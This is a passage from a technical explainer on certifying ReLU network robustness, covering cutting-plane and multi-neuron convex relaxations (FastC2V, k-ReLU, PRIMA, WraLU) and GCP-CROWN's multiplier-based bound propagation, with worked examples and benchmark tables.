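4. It runs the backward pass again and keeps the better of the two bounds.

In the two-neuron example, the first backward pass gives y1 + y2 ≤ 2 + x1, which has a maximum of 3 at x1 = 1. x2 does not affect this bound, and in such cases the implementation takes the midpoint, x2 = 0. The forward pass then gives y1 = y2 = 1.5. These values violate an inequality at each neuron, so the neurons' upper lines become 1 + x2 and 1 − x2, and the second backward pass returns exactly 2. For y1 + y2 − x1, the forward pass starts at x1 = x2 = 0 and gives y1 = y2 = 1. This point violates no inequality, so the bound stays at 2.

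Most networks fall between these cases. In the network that Tjandraatmadja and colleagues solve by hand, the swap lowers the bound from 4 to about 3.83, while the true maximum is 3. A swap can make the bound worse, because the new line replaces the triangle's edge and is looser elsewhere in the box. At x1 = −1, x2 = 1, for instance, the line 1 + x2 allows y1 = 2, while the triangle allows only 1. This may be why further rounds of swapping did not help in their tests.

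### Certified images and running time

The experiments used seven networks and the first 1,000 test images for each, excluding images that the network misclassified. Each table cell gives the number of images certified and the average time per image in seconds. DeepPoly is the baseline for FastC2V, and the linear program with triangles is the baseline for OptC2V. The last column instead counts the images that an attack failed to break, which is the most that any sound verifier could certify.

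| Network | Radius | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle program | OptC2V | Unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | 0.026 | 160 (0.7) | 279 (8.7) | 201 (50.5) | 429 (136.7) | 842 |
| MNIST 9×100 | 0.026 | 182 (1.4) | 269 (19.3) | 223 (385.6) | 384 (759.4) | 820 |
| MNIST 6×200 | 0.015 | 292 (2.4) | 477 (25.2) | 344 (218.2) | 601 (402.8) | 901 |
| MNIST 9×200 | 0.015 | 259 (5.6) | 392 (57.2) | 307 (2,824.7) | 528 (3,450.7) | 911 |
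| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.12 | 162 (0.9) | 274 (5.3) | 242 (23.1) | 436 (55.4) | 746 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.3 | 652 (7.4) | 691 (16.3) | 743 (24.9) | 771 (102.0) | 831 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 2/255 | 359 (2.8) | 390 (15.3) | 373 (38.1) | 398 (104.8) | 482 |

FastC2V certified more images than the triangle linear program on six of the seven networks and was faster on all seven. On the 9×200 network, it took about a minute per image, compared with 47 minutes for the triangle program. Using one well-chosen inequality per neuron can therefore certify more images than solving the triangle relaxation exactly, which is direct evidence that the method gets past the convex relaxation barrier. However, FastC2V took 2 to 14 times as long as DeepPoly.

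OptC2V took 1.2 to 4.1 times as long as its baseline and certified more images on every network, including more than twice as many on the 6×100 network. It closed only 23% to 46% of the gap between the number of images the triangle program certified and the number the attack failed to break. Some of the remaining images may have adversarial examples that the attack missed, but the earlier exact results on small networks suggest that many are robust. On five of the seven networks, OptC2V also certified more images than kPoly's developers had reported for their method, which links several neurons.

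The gains were much smaller on the two networks trained for robustness. OptC2V certified 7% more images than its baseline on the CIFAR-10 network, which was trained against PGD, and 4% more on ConvBig, which was trained with a certified-training method called DiffAI. The baseline was already fairly close to the ceiling on both, so there was less to gain. This fits the earlier finding that the triangle relaxation loses little on networks trained with relaxed bounds, although two networks are weak evidence.

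On the convolutional networks, very small weights made the linear programs numerically unstable and sometimes left them with no solution, so every weight and bound below 10⁻⁵ was set to zero. The linear-program counts for those networks are therefore for slightly altered problems. The running times come from deliberately simple code that handled one neuron at a time on a CPU. A later dual solver runs the same relaxation on a GPU.

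### The same inequalities in an exact solver

In the MIP encoding, the variable a records whether the neuron is active. With the same s_i, p_i and u, the upper bounds of Anderson and colleagues become

y ≤ Σ_{i∈I} s_i·p_i + (u − Σ_{i∈I} s_i)·a,  for every set of inputs I.

If I is empty, this inequality is y ≤ u·a, and if I contains every input, it is y ≤ z − l(1 − a). The big-M formulation uses only these two upper bounds from the family of 2ⁿ. With the whole family, a is 0 or 1 at every corner of the relaxed set, which tends to make MIP solvers faster. Finding the most violated inequality is even simpler than before, because I should contain exactly the inputs whose position is below the current value of a. A solver can therefore start from the big-M formulation and add inequalities as needed.

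Anderson and colleagues tested this on a small MNIST network with 692 ReLUs, at a radius of 0.1 and with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. The big-M formulation, helped by the solver's own general-purpose cuts, ran out of time on 79 of 100 problems and averaged 1,233 seconds. With the new cuts in place of the general-purpose ones, the average was 174 seconds. On a second network, trained with a penalty on large weights, about 73% of the ReLUs were stable, compared with 28% on the first. There the average fell from 435 seconds to 9, and the new method was the fastest on all 100 problems. (All of these averages are geometric means, which give less weight to the slowest runs.)

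Giving each neuron its own copy of its input variables achieves the same tightness without exponentially many constraints. But the number of variables then grows with the product of neighbouring layers' widths, and this version averaged 890 seconds on the first network and 1,120 seconds on the second. *Feed-Forward Neural Networks as a Mixed-Integer Program* (2024) also describes the convex hull as requiring either exponentially many constraints or many extra variables.

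### Choosing an intermediate strength

A partition-based formulation is a compromise between the big-M formulation and the hull. In *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021) divide a neuron's inputs into N groups and form the hull over the groups' weighted sums instead of the individual inputs. A single group gives the big-M formulation, and one group per input gives the full hull. Merging two groups always loosens the relaxation. The formulation needs N extra variables per neuron or, without them, up to 2ᴺ inequalities.

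How the inputs are grouped matters, as well as the number of groups. Tsay and colleagues sort the inputs by weight and cut the list into groups of equal size, so that inputs with similar weights end up together. Random groups did worse, and in some tests worse than the big-M formulation. A linear program can also compute the range of each group's weighted sum, which reflects dependencies among the group's inputs that the hull over a box does not capture.

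On verification problems with a one-hour limit, the two-group formulation solved more problems than big-M in all eight combinations of network and radius. On one CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 0.01, it solved 72 problems against 40 for big-M, and the average time on problems that every version solved fell from 744 seconds to 176. Using four groups gave a tighter relaxation, but solved only 35 of these problems and took 1,041 seconds on average. Four groups did best at finding the worst perturbation for another CIFAR-10 network, solving 85 problems against 69 for two groups and 62 for big-M. Performance on that task declined from about seven groups on.

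Adding the hull's remaining inequalities to big-M as cuts during the search helped at some cut frequencies, but big-M still did worse than the partition-based versions. Finding and adding cuts takes time at each node of the search tree, and Tsay and colleagues cite an earlier verifier that had the best trade-off when it added them at fewer than 0.025% of its nodes.

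## What do constraints linking several neurons add?

In the two-neuron example, relaxing each neuron over all its inputs gave the exact bound on y1 + y2, but it gave a bound of 2 on y1 + y2 − x1, whose true maximum is 1. A multi-neuron constraint can remove this excess.

### When joint constraints add nothing

Joint constraints add nothing to the triangles when the verifier has only separate bounds on each pre-activation. The convex hull of the group is then the product of the triangles, so any point of one triangle can be combined with any point of another.

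To see why, take two neurons and pick one point from each triangle. The first point is a weighted average of points on the first neuron's graph, with weights p₁, p₂ and so on. The second is a weighted average of points on the second neuron's graph, with weights q₁, q₂ and so on. Because the separate bounds don't link the pre-activations, any point on one graph can occur together with any point on the other. If we give the combination of point i on the first graph and point j on the second the weight pᵢqⱼ, the combinations average to the two points we picked, so every convex relaxation must allow that pair. The same argument works for any number of neurons.

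The pre-activations of first-layer neurons that share no inputs vary independently. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, use this to split a verification problem into a separate problem for each neuron, though their verifier uses semidefinite programming rather than linear constraints. They also study pairs of neurons whose shared inputs affect them only through a single number. If each neuron can still be active or inactive at every value of that number, the convex hull of the pair is the two single-neuron hulls combined, with the number taking the same value in both. So even some neurons that share inputs need no constraint linking their outputs, provided that each neuron's relaxation includes that shared number.

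### The joint cut in the example

The neurons in the example share both inputs with different weights, and their pre-activations fill the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2 instead of a square. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2,

y1 + y2 = (z1 + z2)/2 + (|z1| + |z2|)/2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1.

This inequality is a cut. Since z1 + z2 = 2x1, it becomes y1 + y2 ≤ x1 + 1, which gives the exact bounds y1 + y2 − x1 ≤ 1 and y1 + y2 ≤ 2.

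The cut also makes the upper edges of both triangles redundant. Since y2 ≥ 0 and y2 ≥ z2, 2y2 − z2 is never negative. Dropping it from the cut leaves 2y1 − z1 ≤ 2, which is the upper edge for the first neuron, and the same argument gives the upper edge for the second. The relaxation is therefore tighter with one joint inequality than with the two separate ones it replaces.

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, use the same two neurons to introduce their method, k-ReLU. Their network goes on to compute y1 + 2y2, and the task is to prove that this never exceeds 4. The triangles give a bound of 5. With the joint cut,

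y1 + 2y2 ≤ (1 + x1) + (1 + (x1 − x2)/2) ≤ 4,

and the network reaches 4 at x1 = 1, x2 = −1.

### How k-ReLU finds the constraints

In a real network, nobody knows the set of possible pre-activations in advance, and no simple formula gives the cut. For each layer, k-ReLU goes through the following steps:

1. **Choose the groups.** Divide the unstable neurons into separate groups of k, putting the neurons whose triangles have the largest areas together.
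2. **Bound the group's pre-activations.** Compute an upper bound on a₁z₁ + … + aₖzₖ for every choice of coefficients from −1, 0 and 1, except all zeros. The resulting 3ᵏ − 1 inequalities define a polytope, a region with flat sides.
3. **Split the polytope by ReLU state.** Fixing each neuron as active or inactive gives up to 2ᵏ pieces, and the outputs are exact linear functions on each.
4. **Compute the hull.** Find the convex hull of all the pieces. The inequalities that describe it are the group's constraints.
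5. **Solve a linear program.** Add the constraints from all groups to the program, and use it to tighten l and u for later neurons or to bound the margin.

Step 2 accounts for the dependence between neurons. Singh and colleagues compute the bounds with DeepPoly, which treats a combination such as z1 + z2 like another neuron. In the example, the separate bounds on z1 and z2 only give z1 + z2 ≤ 4, but substituting the weights before taking the maximum gives z1 + z2 = 2x1 ≤ 2. The eight inequalities for the pair describe the diamond exactly.

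In deeper layers, step 2 usually gives only an outer approximation of the ideal polytope, which is the projection of the layer's whole relaxed set onto the group and takes too long to compute. If the bounds on the combinations are no better than those obtained by adding separate bounds, the polytope is a box and the method returns the triangles. If the polytope is strictly smaller than the box, the joint relaxation of the group is strictly smaller than the product of triangles, although the extra tightness may not improve the bound on the margin being verified.

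Step 4 limits the size of the groups. The hull lies in 2k dimensions, because each neuron contributes a pre-activation and an output, and the time to compute it exactly can grow exponentially with k. For groups of more than three neurons, Singh and colleagues therefore compute hulls for smaller subsets and combine the constraints. Their 5-ReLU, for instance, uses the ten triples within each group of five, so none of its constraints involves more than three neurons.

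Because the groups contain only unstable neurons, k-ReLU can miss dependencies that involve stable ones. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, note that k-ReLU reduces to the triangle relaxation in some cases. One example is a network that computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1 as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). Only one neuron is unstable, so there is nothing to group it with. The triangle relaxation bounds the ReLU's output y by y ≤ (1 + x1 − x2)/2, which allows the network's output to reach 1.5 at x1 = x2 = 1, while the true maximum is 1.

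The inequality y ≤ 1 − x2, which relates one neuron to its inputs, makes the bound exact. Constraints of this kind fail on y1 + y2 − x1, where k-ReLU works, but k-ReLU fails here, so neither approach is always better. Mao and colleagues study a stronger relaxation that relates up to k outputs to all the layer's pre-activations, including those of stable neurons.

### How PRIMA handles more groups

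Groups that don't overlap leave out most pairs of neurons. If a layer's 99 unstable neurons form 33 separate triples, each neuron shares a constraint with only two of the other 98. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) lets the groups overlap. It partitions the layer into sets of, say, 100 neurons and chooses many groups within each set, limiting how many neurons any two groups share. A set of 100 neurons contains 161,700 triples, but at most 1,650 remain if no two triples may share more than one neuron.

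PRIMA bounds each group's pre-activations with the same 3ᵏ − 1 inequalities as k-ReLU. It saves time by adding the outputs to the hull one at a time, so that the early steps involve fewer dimensions. Müller and colleagues demonstrate this on the diamond from the example with its top cut off by z2 ≤ 1.2:

1. Split the diamond at z1 = 0, and split each half again at z2 = 0.
2. In the half with z1 ≤ 0, set y2 = z2 where z2 is positive and y2 = 0 where it is negative.
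3. Compute the hull of these two pieces in the three variables z1, z2 and y2. This yields y2 ≤ 0.375z2 + 0.75, which is the triangle's upper edge, and a new inequality, 2y2 ≤ 2 + z1 + z2.
4. Do the same in the half with z1 ≥ 0, where the new inequality is 2y2 ≤ 2 − z1 + z2.
5. Set y1 = 0 in the half with z1 ≤ 0 and y1 = z1 in the other, and compute the hull of the two halves. The result includes the joint cut 2y1 + 2y2 ≤ 2 + z1 + z2.

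The hulls are approximate. A polytope can be described by its corners, which make hulls easy to compute, or by its inequalities, which make intersections easy to compute, but converting between the two is generally slow. PRIMA works with dual polytopes, which swap the corners and inequalities of the originals. The hull of two polytopes then corresponds to the intersection of their duals.

The standard algorithm computes this intersection by adding one inequality at a time, and the number of corners can grow very large along the way. PRIMA adds all of one polytope's inequalities to the other at once. It draws a line from each corner that satisfies them to each corner that doesn't, and records the first point where the line meets the boundary of an added inequality. It then swaps the two polytopes, repeats these steps and pools the results. This method may miss some corners of the intersection,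 but every point it finds lies in the intersection and so gives a valid inequality for the original hull. The approximation is therefore sound, though it can be looser than the exact hull. It is exact for polytopes of up to three dimensions.

Müller and colleagues compared PRIMA's method with computing exact hulls on groups of three neurons from an MNIST network. PRIMA's method was 200 times faster on average, and the volume of its constraint sets was only a few percent larger. It also produced a quarter as many constraints, which made the linear programs easier to solve. Over 100 images, both methods certified the same number, but PRIMA's took an eighth of the total running time. For a group of four neurons, the exact computation took several minutes and PRIMA's took less than 50 milliseconds.

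### Building the upper faces directly

*ReLU Hull Approximation* (Ma, Li and Bai, 2024) presents WraLU, a method that only has to find the upper side of the hull, one output at a time. The lower side is already known because it consists of the ReLU's own linear pieces.

They use the same cut-off diamond as an example. When WraLU adds y1, the lower side has a flat piece where z1 ≤ 0 and a rising piece where z1 ≥ 0. For each outer edge of these pieces, WraLU looks for a corner such that the plane through the edge and the corner has the whole lower side on or below it. The edge of the flat piece along z1 + z2 = −2 and the corner with z1 = 2, z2 = 0 and y1 = 2 give the plane 2y1 = 2 + z1 + z2. Its mirror image is 2y1 = 2 + z1 − z2. Together these two planes give

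y1 ≤ 1 + z1/2 − |z2|/2.

The triangle's upper edge is the same except that it lacks the last term, which lowers the bound on y1 when z2 is a large positive or negative number. WraLU then adds y2 in the same way, starting from the polytope just built. The number of upper faces depends only on the number of outer edges, which keeps the set of constraints small.

Ma and colleagues tested WraLU on randomly generated polytopes with two to four neurons. Its approximations were 5% to 20% as large as those from separate triangles and 40% to 70% as large as PRIMA's. It was up to 30 times faster than PRIMA's hull method and could handle eight neurons within ten seconds. However, random polytopes may exaggerate the benefit of joint constraints. On the groups that Müller and colleagues took from a real network, joint constraints reduced the volume to about a third of the triangles' volume. Because this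 volume is six-dimensional, the average reduction in each direction is only about 17%.

### Certified images and running time

The verifier kPoly combines k-ReLU with DeepPoly. The table compares it with PRIMA on the correctly classified images among the first 1,000 test images. It lists the number of images certified and the average time per image in seconds. Müller and colleagues used groups of three throughout. The times come from different machines.

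| Network | Training | Radius | k in kPoly | kPoly | PRIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | Ordinary | 0.026 | 3 | 441 (307) | 510 (159) |
| MNIST 9×100 | Ordinary | 0.026 | 2 | 369 (171) | 428 (301) |
| MNIST 6×200 | Ordinary | 0.015 | 2 | 574 (187) | 690 (224) |
| MNIST 9×200 | Ordinary | 0.015 | 2 | 506 (464) | 624 (395) |
| MNIST ConvBig | On relaxed bounds | 0.3 | 5 | 736 (40) | 775 (11) |
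| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | Against attacks | 2/255 | varies | 399 (86) | 446 (13) |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | Against attacks | 2/255 | 5 | 459 (346) | 483 (176) |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | On relaxed bounds | 8/255 | varies | 245 (91) | 249 (64) |

PRIMA certified more images than kPoly on every network, and more than OptC2V, the linear-program verifier that relaxes each neuron over its inputs, on all six networks for which OptC2V had results. On the four networks with ordinary training, PRIMA failed to certify between 211 and 392 images that an attack had also failed to break. The gains were small on the ResNet, where DeepPoly alone certified 243 images, six fewer than PRIMA, in 12 seconds each.

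Other techniques besides joint constraints contribute to these numbers. On the first four networks, both verifiers also solve linear programs to tighten l and u, and they use the exact MIP encoding to tighten the bounds for the second ReLU layer. On the convolutional networks, PRIMA also encodes some neurons in the last layers exactly.

Singh and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on MNIST ConvSmall, a network on which kPoly doesn't tighten l and u, so the gain comes from the joint constraints alone. On the first 100 images, the same verifier certified 20 with separate triangles and 35 with joint constraints. The triangles took 9 seconds per image, whereas kPoly averaged 477 seconds over its full test on this network.

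PRIMA can run on much larger networks, but its gain there depends on the radius. Müller and colleagues tested it on a network with over 100,000 neurons that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. At a radius of 2/255, a GPU version of DeepPoly certified a range of angles 19.6° wide, and PRIMA narrowed it to 16.5°. At 1/255, PRIMA lowered the certified average error only from 10.35° to 10.17°, while the time per image rose from 1.6 to 130 seconds.

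### Where larger groups stop helping

Singh and colleagues measured the effect of group size on the 9×200 network by computing the volume of the box around its outputs. The volume was 4.5 × 10¹⁴ with separate triangles, 5.1 × 10⁷ with pairs and 3.0 × 10⁵ with triples. These differences are so large partly because the box has ten dimensions, one for each digit. The tenth root of the volume gives a typical width for one output, which falls from 29 to 5.9 to 3.5. The range of an output is therefore about five times narrower with pairs than with separate triangles, and another 1.7 times narrower with triples.

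A simple case shows why the gains shrink as the groups grow. Suppose twelve pre-activations satisfy |z1| + … + |z12| ≤ 2, and consider the point where all of them are 0. Separate triangles allow each output there to be 1, for a total of 12. Joint constraints on every pair lower the maximum total to 6, on every triple to 4, and on every group of four to 3. The hull of the whole group lowers it to 1.

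Overlap matters here too. Six separate pairs are enough to lower the bound on the sum of all twelve outputs to 6. But if neurons 1 and 2 are in different pairs, the relaxation still allows y1 + y2 = 2, although the true maximum is 1.

Each neuron added to a group increases the computation that group needs. Going from three neurons to four raises the number of input inequalities from 26 to 80. The worst-case time of PRIMA's hull method grows with the fourth power of this number, so this increase alone multiplies the worst-case time by about 90.

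Müller and colleagues found that their faster method worked best when it processed many small groups. They used k = 3 in all their experiments, although PRIMA can handle larger groups. Results on the 6×100 network give some support for this choice. kPoly also used triples there, but PRIMA certified 69 more images in about half the time, so larger groups can't explain the improvement. The likely reasons are that PRIMA's groups overlap and that it uses more of them, though the two verifiers also differ in other ways.

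How the verifier picks the groups may matter less. When Singh and colleagues grouped neurons randomly instead of by triangle area on MNIST ConvSmall, the bounds got worse, but the number of certified images fell only from 35 to 34. This is a single test on 100 images, and it doesn't show whether a verifier could save time by applying joint constraints to only a few neurons.

More exact hulls don't seem to certify many more images either. PRIMA's approximate hulls certified as many images as exact ones in the basic comparison. When Ma and colleagues put WraLU's tighter hulls into PRIMA and ran it on 22 networks, it certified a comparable number of images, and verification time fell by up to half. The error in each group's hull was apparently no longer the main obstacle. If the bounds on a group's pre-activations are too loose, no hull method can make up for the resulting loss, because every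 hull starts from those bounds.

A newer method may do better. *Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions* (Ma, Wang and Bai, 2025) extends the approach to sigmoid, tanh and max pooling, and reports certifying up to 20 more images than PRIMA out of 100 benchmark images. The gain for ReLU networks alone may be smaller.

Once the hulls can be computed quickly, solving the linear programs takes most of the remaining time. Müller and colleagues identify PRIMA's CPU-based solver as its main bottleneck and suggest combining the constraints with a GPU-based solver. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) later used PRIMA's constraints inside branch and bound.

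## How does gradient descent compute a bound with extra constraints?

A linear-program solver accepts any linear constraint but is slow on large networks. Bound propagation is fast, but it replaces each ReLU with a linear function of that neuron's own pre-activation, so it can't directly use a constraint that involves two neurons, such as y1 + y2 ≤ x1 + 1. Using Lagrangian duality, the verifier replaces the constraint with a term added to the quantity it is bounding. This term is the constraint's slack times a non-negative multiplier. Bound propagation can handle the new quantity, and gradient descent adjusts the multiplier to tighten the bound.

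### One constraint and one multiplier

In the two-neuron example, the triangles alone give y1 + y2 ≤ 3, while the true maximum is 2. The slack of the cut is x1 + 1 − y1 − y2, which is never negative in a true computation. For a multiplier β ≥ 0, consider

y1 + y2 + β(x1 + 1 − y1 − y2).

In every true computation this is at least y1 + y2, so its maximum over the triangles is an upper bound on the true maximum of y1 + y2 for any β ≥ 0. A negative β would subtract from y1 + y2 wherever the constraint holds with strict inequality, and the result could fall below the true maximum.

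Collecting terms gives (1 − β)(y1 + y2) + βx1 + β. If β is at most 1, the outputs have a non-negative coefficient, so the maximum lies on the upper edges of the triangles, where y1 + y2 = 2 + x1. The expression becomes 2 − β + x1, which is at most 3 − β. If β is above 1, the coefficient is negative and the maximum uses the smallest outputs the triangles allow, which are the true ones. The expression then equals 2 at x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and β at x1 = x2 = 0, and no other input gives more than the larger of these. For any β ≥ 0, the bound is

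max(3 − β, 2, β).

Gradient descent can start from β = 0, where the cut has no effect. The slope of the bound is the slack at the relaxed maximum, where x1 = 1 and y1 + y2 = 3. The slack there is −1, so the bound falls by 1 for each unit increase in β. Raising β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25 gives bounds of 3, 2.75, 2.5, 2.25 and 2. The bound stays at 2 until β = 2, then rises back to 3 at β = 3, which is no better than having no cut.

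The optimiser can stop at any time because every step gives a sound bound. If the threshold is 2.5, the proof is complete at β = 0.75, before the bound reaches its best value. A solver that instead searches the points of the relaxation approaches the relaxed maximum from below. Stopping it early proves nothing, because another point may still exceed the threshold.

Finding the multipliers that give the best bound is called the dual problem. For a linear program, the best dual bound equals the program's optimum, so any gap between a computed bound and the optimum comes from multipliers that have not yet reached their best values.

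Step size matters when only one value of β gives the tightest bound. For y1 + y2 − x1, the same calculation gives a bound of max(2 − β, β), which is exact only at β = 1. Starting from zero, steps of 0.25 land on 1. Steps of 0.3 reach 0.9, overshoot to 1.2, and then alternate between the two, so the bound never gets below 1.1. Optimisers therefore shrink their steps over time, and the verifier can keep the best bound found so far.

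### α-CROWN: optimising the lower slopes

Ordinary bound propagation already contains multipliers of this kind. The triangle has two lower edges, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. When a neuron's output has a positive coefficient, a verifier can give the edges weights of 1 − α and α, which produces the lower line y ≥ αz. Choosing the slope α therefore divides a fixed weight between the two constraints.

Most methods fix the slopes with a local rule that chooses the lines enclosing the smallest area around the activation function, although these lines may not give the tightest bound on the output (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026, *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*). For a ReLU, this rule sets the slope α to 1 when u > −l and to 0 when u < −l.

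The two-neuron example shows what the rule can miss. Take the minimum of y1 + y2 − x1, which is truly 0. With slopes α1 and α2, the lower bound is

−|α1 + α2 − 1| − |α1 − α2|.

Both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so the area is the same for every slope and the rule does not determine which slope to use. Setting each slope to 0 or 1 gives −1 in all four combinations, but setting both to 0.5 gives the exact answer, 0. Raising both slopes together from 0 to 0.25 to 0.5 gives −1, −0.5 and 0.

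The verifier α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by following the gradient of the final bound. Every slope from 0 to 1 is valid, so it doesn't need a new proof of soundness at each step. Kern and colleagues extend this idea to other activation functions. For a function f and any slope m, they compute the offset as the maximum of f(z) − mz for z between l and u. The resulting line lies on or above f on that interval, so gradient descent can change the slope freely.

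Better slopes still cannot get past the convex relaxation barrier.

### β-CROWN: multipliers for splits

When branch and bound fixes a ReLU as active or inactive, it restricts the inputs to those with z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0, respectively. Plain bound propagation does not use this restriction and still takes its minimum or maximum over the whole box.

Suppose both neurons of the example are inactive, and the verifier needs an upper bound on x1 in this case. The restrictions are x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0, and adding them shows that x1 is at most 0. The box alone only gives x1 ≤ 1. With a multiplier β on each restriction, the quantity to bound becomes

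x1 − β(x1 + x2) − β(x1 − x2) = (1 − 2β)x1,

whose maximum over the box is |1 − 2β|. At β = 0.5 this is 0, the exact answer.

The verifier β-CROWN adds one such multiplier for each split and optimises it together with the slopes. A split involves only one pre-activation, so the backward pass of bound propagation only needs to add the multiplier to that neuron's coefficient or subtract it.

### GCP-CROWN: multipliers for any cut

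GCP-CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, accepts constraints on any variables in any hidden layers. Let a⁽ⁱ⁾ be the 0-or-1 variables of layer i, relaxed to values between 0 and 1. A set of N cuts has the form

Σᵢ (H⁽ⁱ⁾z⁽ⁱ⁾ + G⁽ⁱ⁾y⁽ⁱ⁾ + Q⁽ⁱ⁾a⁽ⁱ⁾) ≤ d.

Each matrix has one row per cut. H contains the coefficients of the pre-activations, G contains those of the outputs, and Q contains those of the 0-or-1 variables. The offsets are in d. In the example, x1 = (z1 + z2)/2, so the joint cut has coefficients −1/2 and −1/2 in H, 1 and 1 in G, zeros in Q, and an offset of 1. A split constraint has a single 1 or −1 in H and zeros everywhere else, so β-CROWN is a special case.

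To bound the margin from below, the verifier subtracts d from the left side of the constraints, weights the result by the multipliers β, and adds it to the margin. This added term is never positive when the network runs on an actual input, so the minimum of the sum is a sound lower bound. The backward pass then works as usual, except that every layer contributes extra coefficients.

Let ν⁽ⁱ⁾ hold the coefficients of the pre-activations z⁽ⁱ⁾, starting with ν⁽ᴸ⁾ = 1 at the margin. (Zhang and colleagues use the opposite sign.) Substituting z⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾y⁽ⁱ⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ and adding the cuts' share gives the coefficients of the outputs:

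ν̂⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ᵀν⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ + G⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀβ.

Next, the pass replaces each neuron's output. For one neuron, let η and q be its entries in H⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀβ and Q⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀβ. These are the cuts' total weights on the neuron's pre-activation and on its 0-or-1 variable, respectively.

| Neuron | New coefficient ν of z | Constant added to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Active | ν̂ + η | 0 |
| Inactive | η | 0 |
| Unstable, ν̂ ≥ 0 | αν̂ + η | min(q, 0) |
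| Unstable, ν̂ < 0 | −π + η | min(lπ, q − u(\|ν̂\| − π)) |

Here π = (u|ν̂| − q)/(u − l), moved to the nearest end of the interval from 0 to |ν̂| if it falls outside. At the input, the pass takes the minimum over the box. The bound is

g(α, β) = ν⁽¹⁾ᵀW⁽¹⁾x₀ − ε‖W⁽¹⁾ᵀν⁽¹⁾‖₁ + Σᵢ ν⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀb⁽ⁱ⁾ + (sum of the constants) − βᵀd.

The formula for π in the paper's theorem has +q but should have −q, which follows from the lemma behind the theorem. Using +q can produce a false bound.

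In the example with margin 2.5 − y1 − y2 and β below 1, each output has the coefficient β − 1. The formula gives π = (1 − β)/2 and a constant of β − 1 for each neuron, and each pre-activation ends up with the coefficient −1/2. The pre-activation terms sum to −x1, whose minimum is −1. The lower bound on the margin is 2.5 − 1 − 2(1 − β) − β = β − 0.5, which agrees with the upper bound of 3 − β on y1 + y2.

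### What the 0-or-1 variables do

The triangle's upper edge combines the exact encoding's two upper bounds in the proportion that cancels the variable a. If no cut involves a, then q = 0 and the formula for π reduces to this edge, with slope u/(u − l).

A cut on a changes the best proportion. If l = −1, u = 1 and ν̂ = −1, the usual value of π is 0.5. A weight of q = 0.5 lowers it to 0.25, so the line that replaces the neuron becomes flatter. In effect, the multipliers can change the slopes of upper lines that α-CROWN keeps fixed.

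Cuts on these variables can express which neurons are active together. For instance, if z2 = z1 + 1, the second neuron must be active whenever the first is, which gives the cut a1 ≤ a2. Zhang and colleagues took cuts from CPLEX, a commercial MIP solver, for 39 hard verification problems. All 65,647 cuts involved at least one 0-or-1 variable, and 99.5% involved variables from more than one layer. Constraints on the inputs and outputs of a single ReLU layer, like those of PRIMA, therefore cover only a small part of what a general solver uses.

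### The algorithm

One run of GCP-CROWN on a fixed set of cuts goes as follows:

1. Compute l and u for every neuron with ordinary bound propagation. Choose starting slopes, and start the multiplier of each new cut at zero.
2. Run the backward pass with the current α and β to get the bound g(α, β).
3. If the bound is not negative, stop, because the property holds. Otherwise, keep the bound if it is the best so far.
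4. Compute the gradient of the bound with respect to every slope and every multiplier, using the same automatic differentiation that trains networks.
5. Move α and β a short way in the direction that raises the bound.
6. Project them back to admissible values: set negative multipliers to 0, slopes below 0 to 0, and slopes above 1 to 1.
7. Return to step 2 until the iterations run out.

Without the projection, a step could make a multiplier negative, and the bound might then be false. The projection takes only one comparison per multiplier, so it adds almost nothing to the running time.

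Adding a cut cannot worsen the best available bound, because its new multipliers start at zero, whereas swapping lines in FastC2V can. The verifier can therefore add cuts while it is running. Zhang and colleagues run the MIP solver on the CPU and bound propagation on the GPU, sending new cuts to the GPU as the solver finds them. This method became part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2022 verification competition.

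Each iteration requires a backward pass, a gradient computation and the products of β with H, G and Q. The hard problems used 1,683 cuts on average and up to 4,162. In dense form, a cut needs up to three coefficients per hidden neuron. The smallest network in that benchmark has 3,172 ReLUs, so an average set of cuts would take about 16 million numbers, or 64 megabytes at four bytes each. Sparse storage takes less memory. The cuts hold for the whole problem, so all branch-and-bound cases can share them, and each needs only its own multipliers and slopes.

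### The shortfall

Even the best α and β can leave GCP-CROWN short of the linear program's optimum. The formula for π maximises one neuron's constant, but π also sets the coefficient that the neuron passes to earlier layers, and the formula doesn't include the effect there. Zhang and colleagues note that optimising π as well could close this gap but would add parameters.

Stopping early may loosen the bound more. Zhang and colleagues run 20 iterations with Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients so that each parameter usually moves by about the learning rate or less. In most of their experiments, the learning rate was 0.1 for the slopes and 0.02 for the multipliers. Both rates shrank by a tenth after each iteration, so the multiplier steps add up to at most about 0.18. With these settings, the bound in the two-neuron example would fall only from 3 to about 2.82, although the cut could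 lower it to 2.

This arithmetic doesn't show how far real runs fall short. The best multiplier depends on how the cut is scaled, since multiplying both sides of the inequality by ten divides that multiplier by ten. Branch and bound can also pass multipliers from a case to its subcases, so later runs continue where earlier ones stopped.

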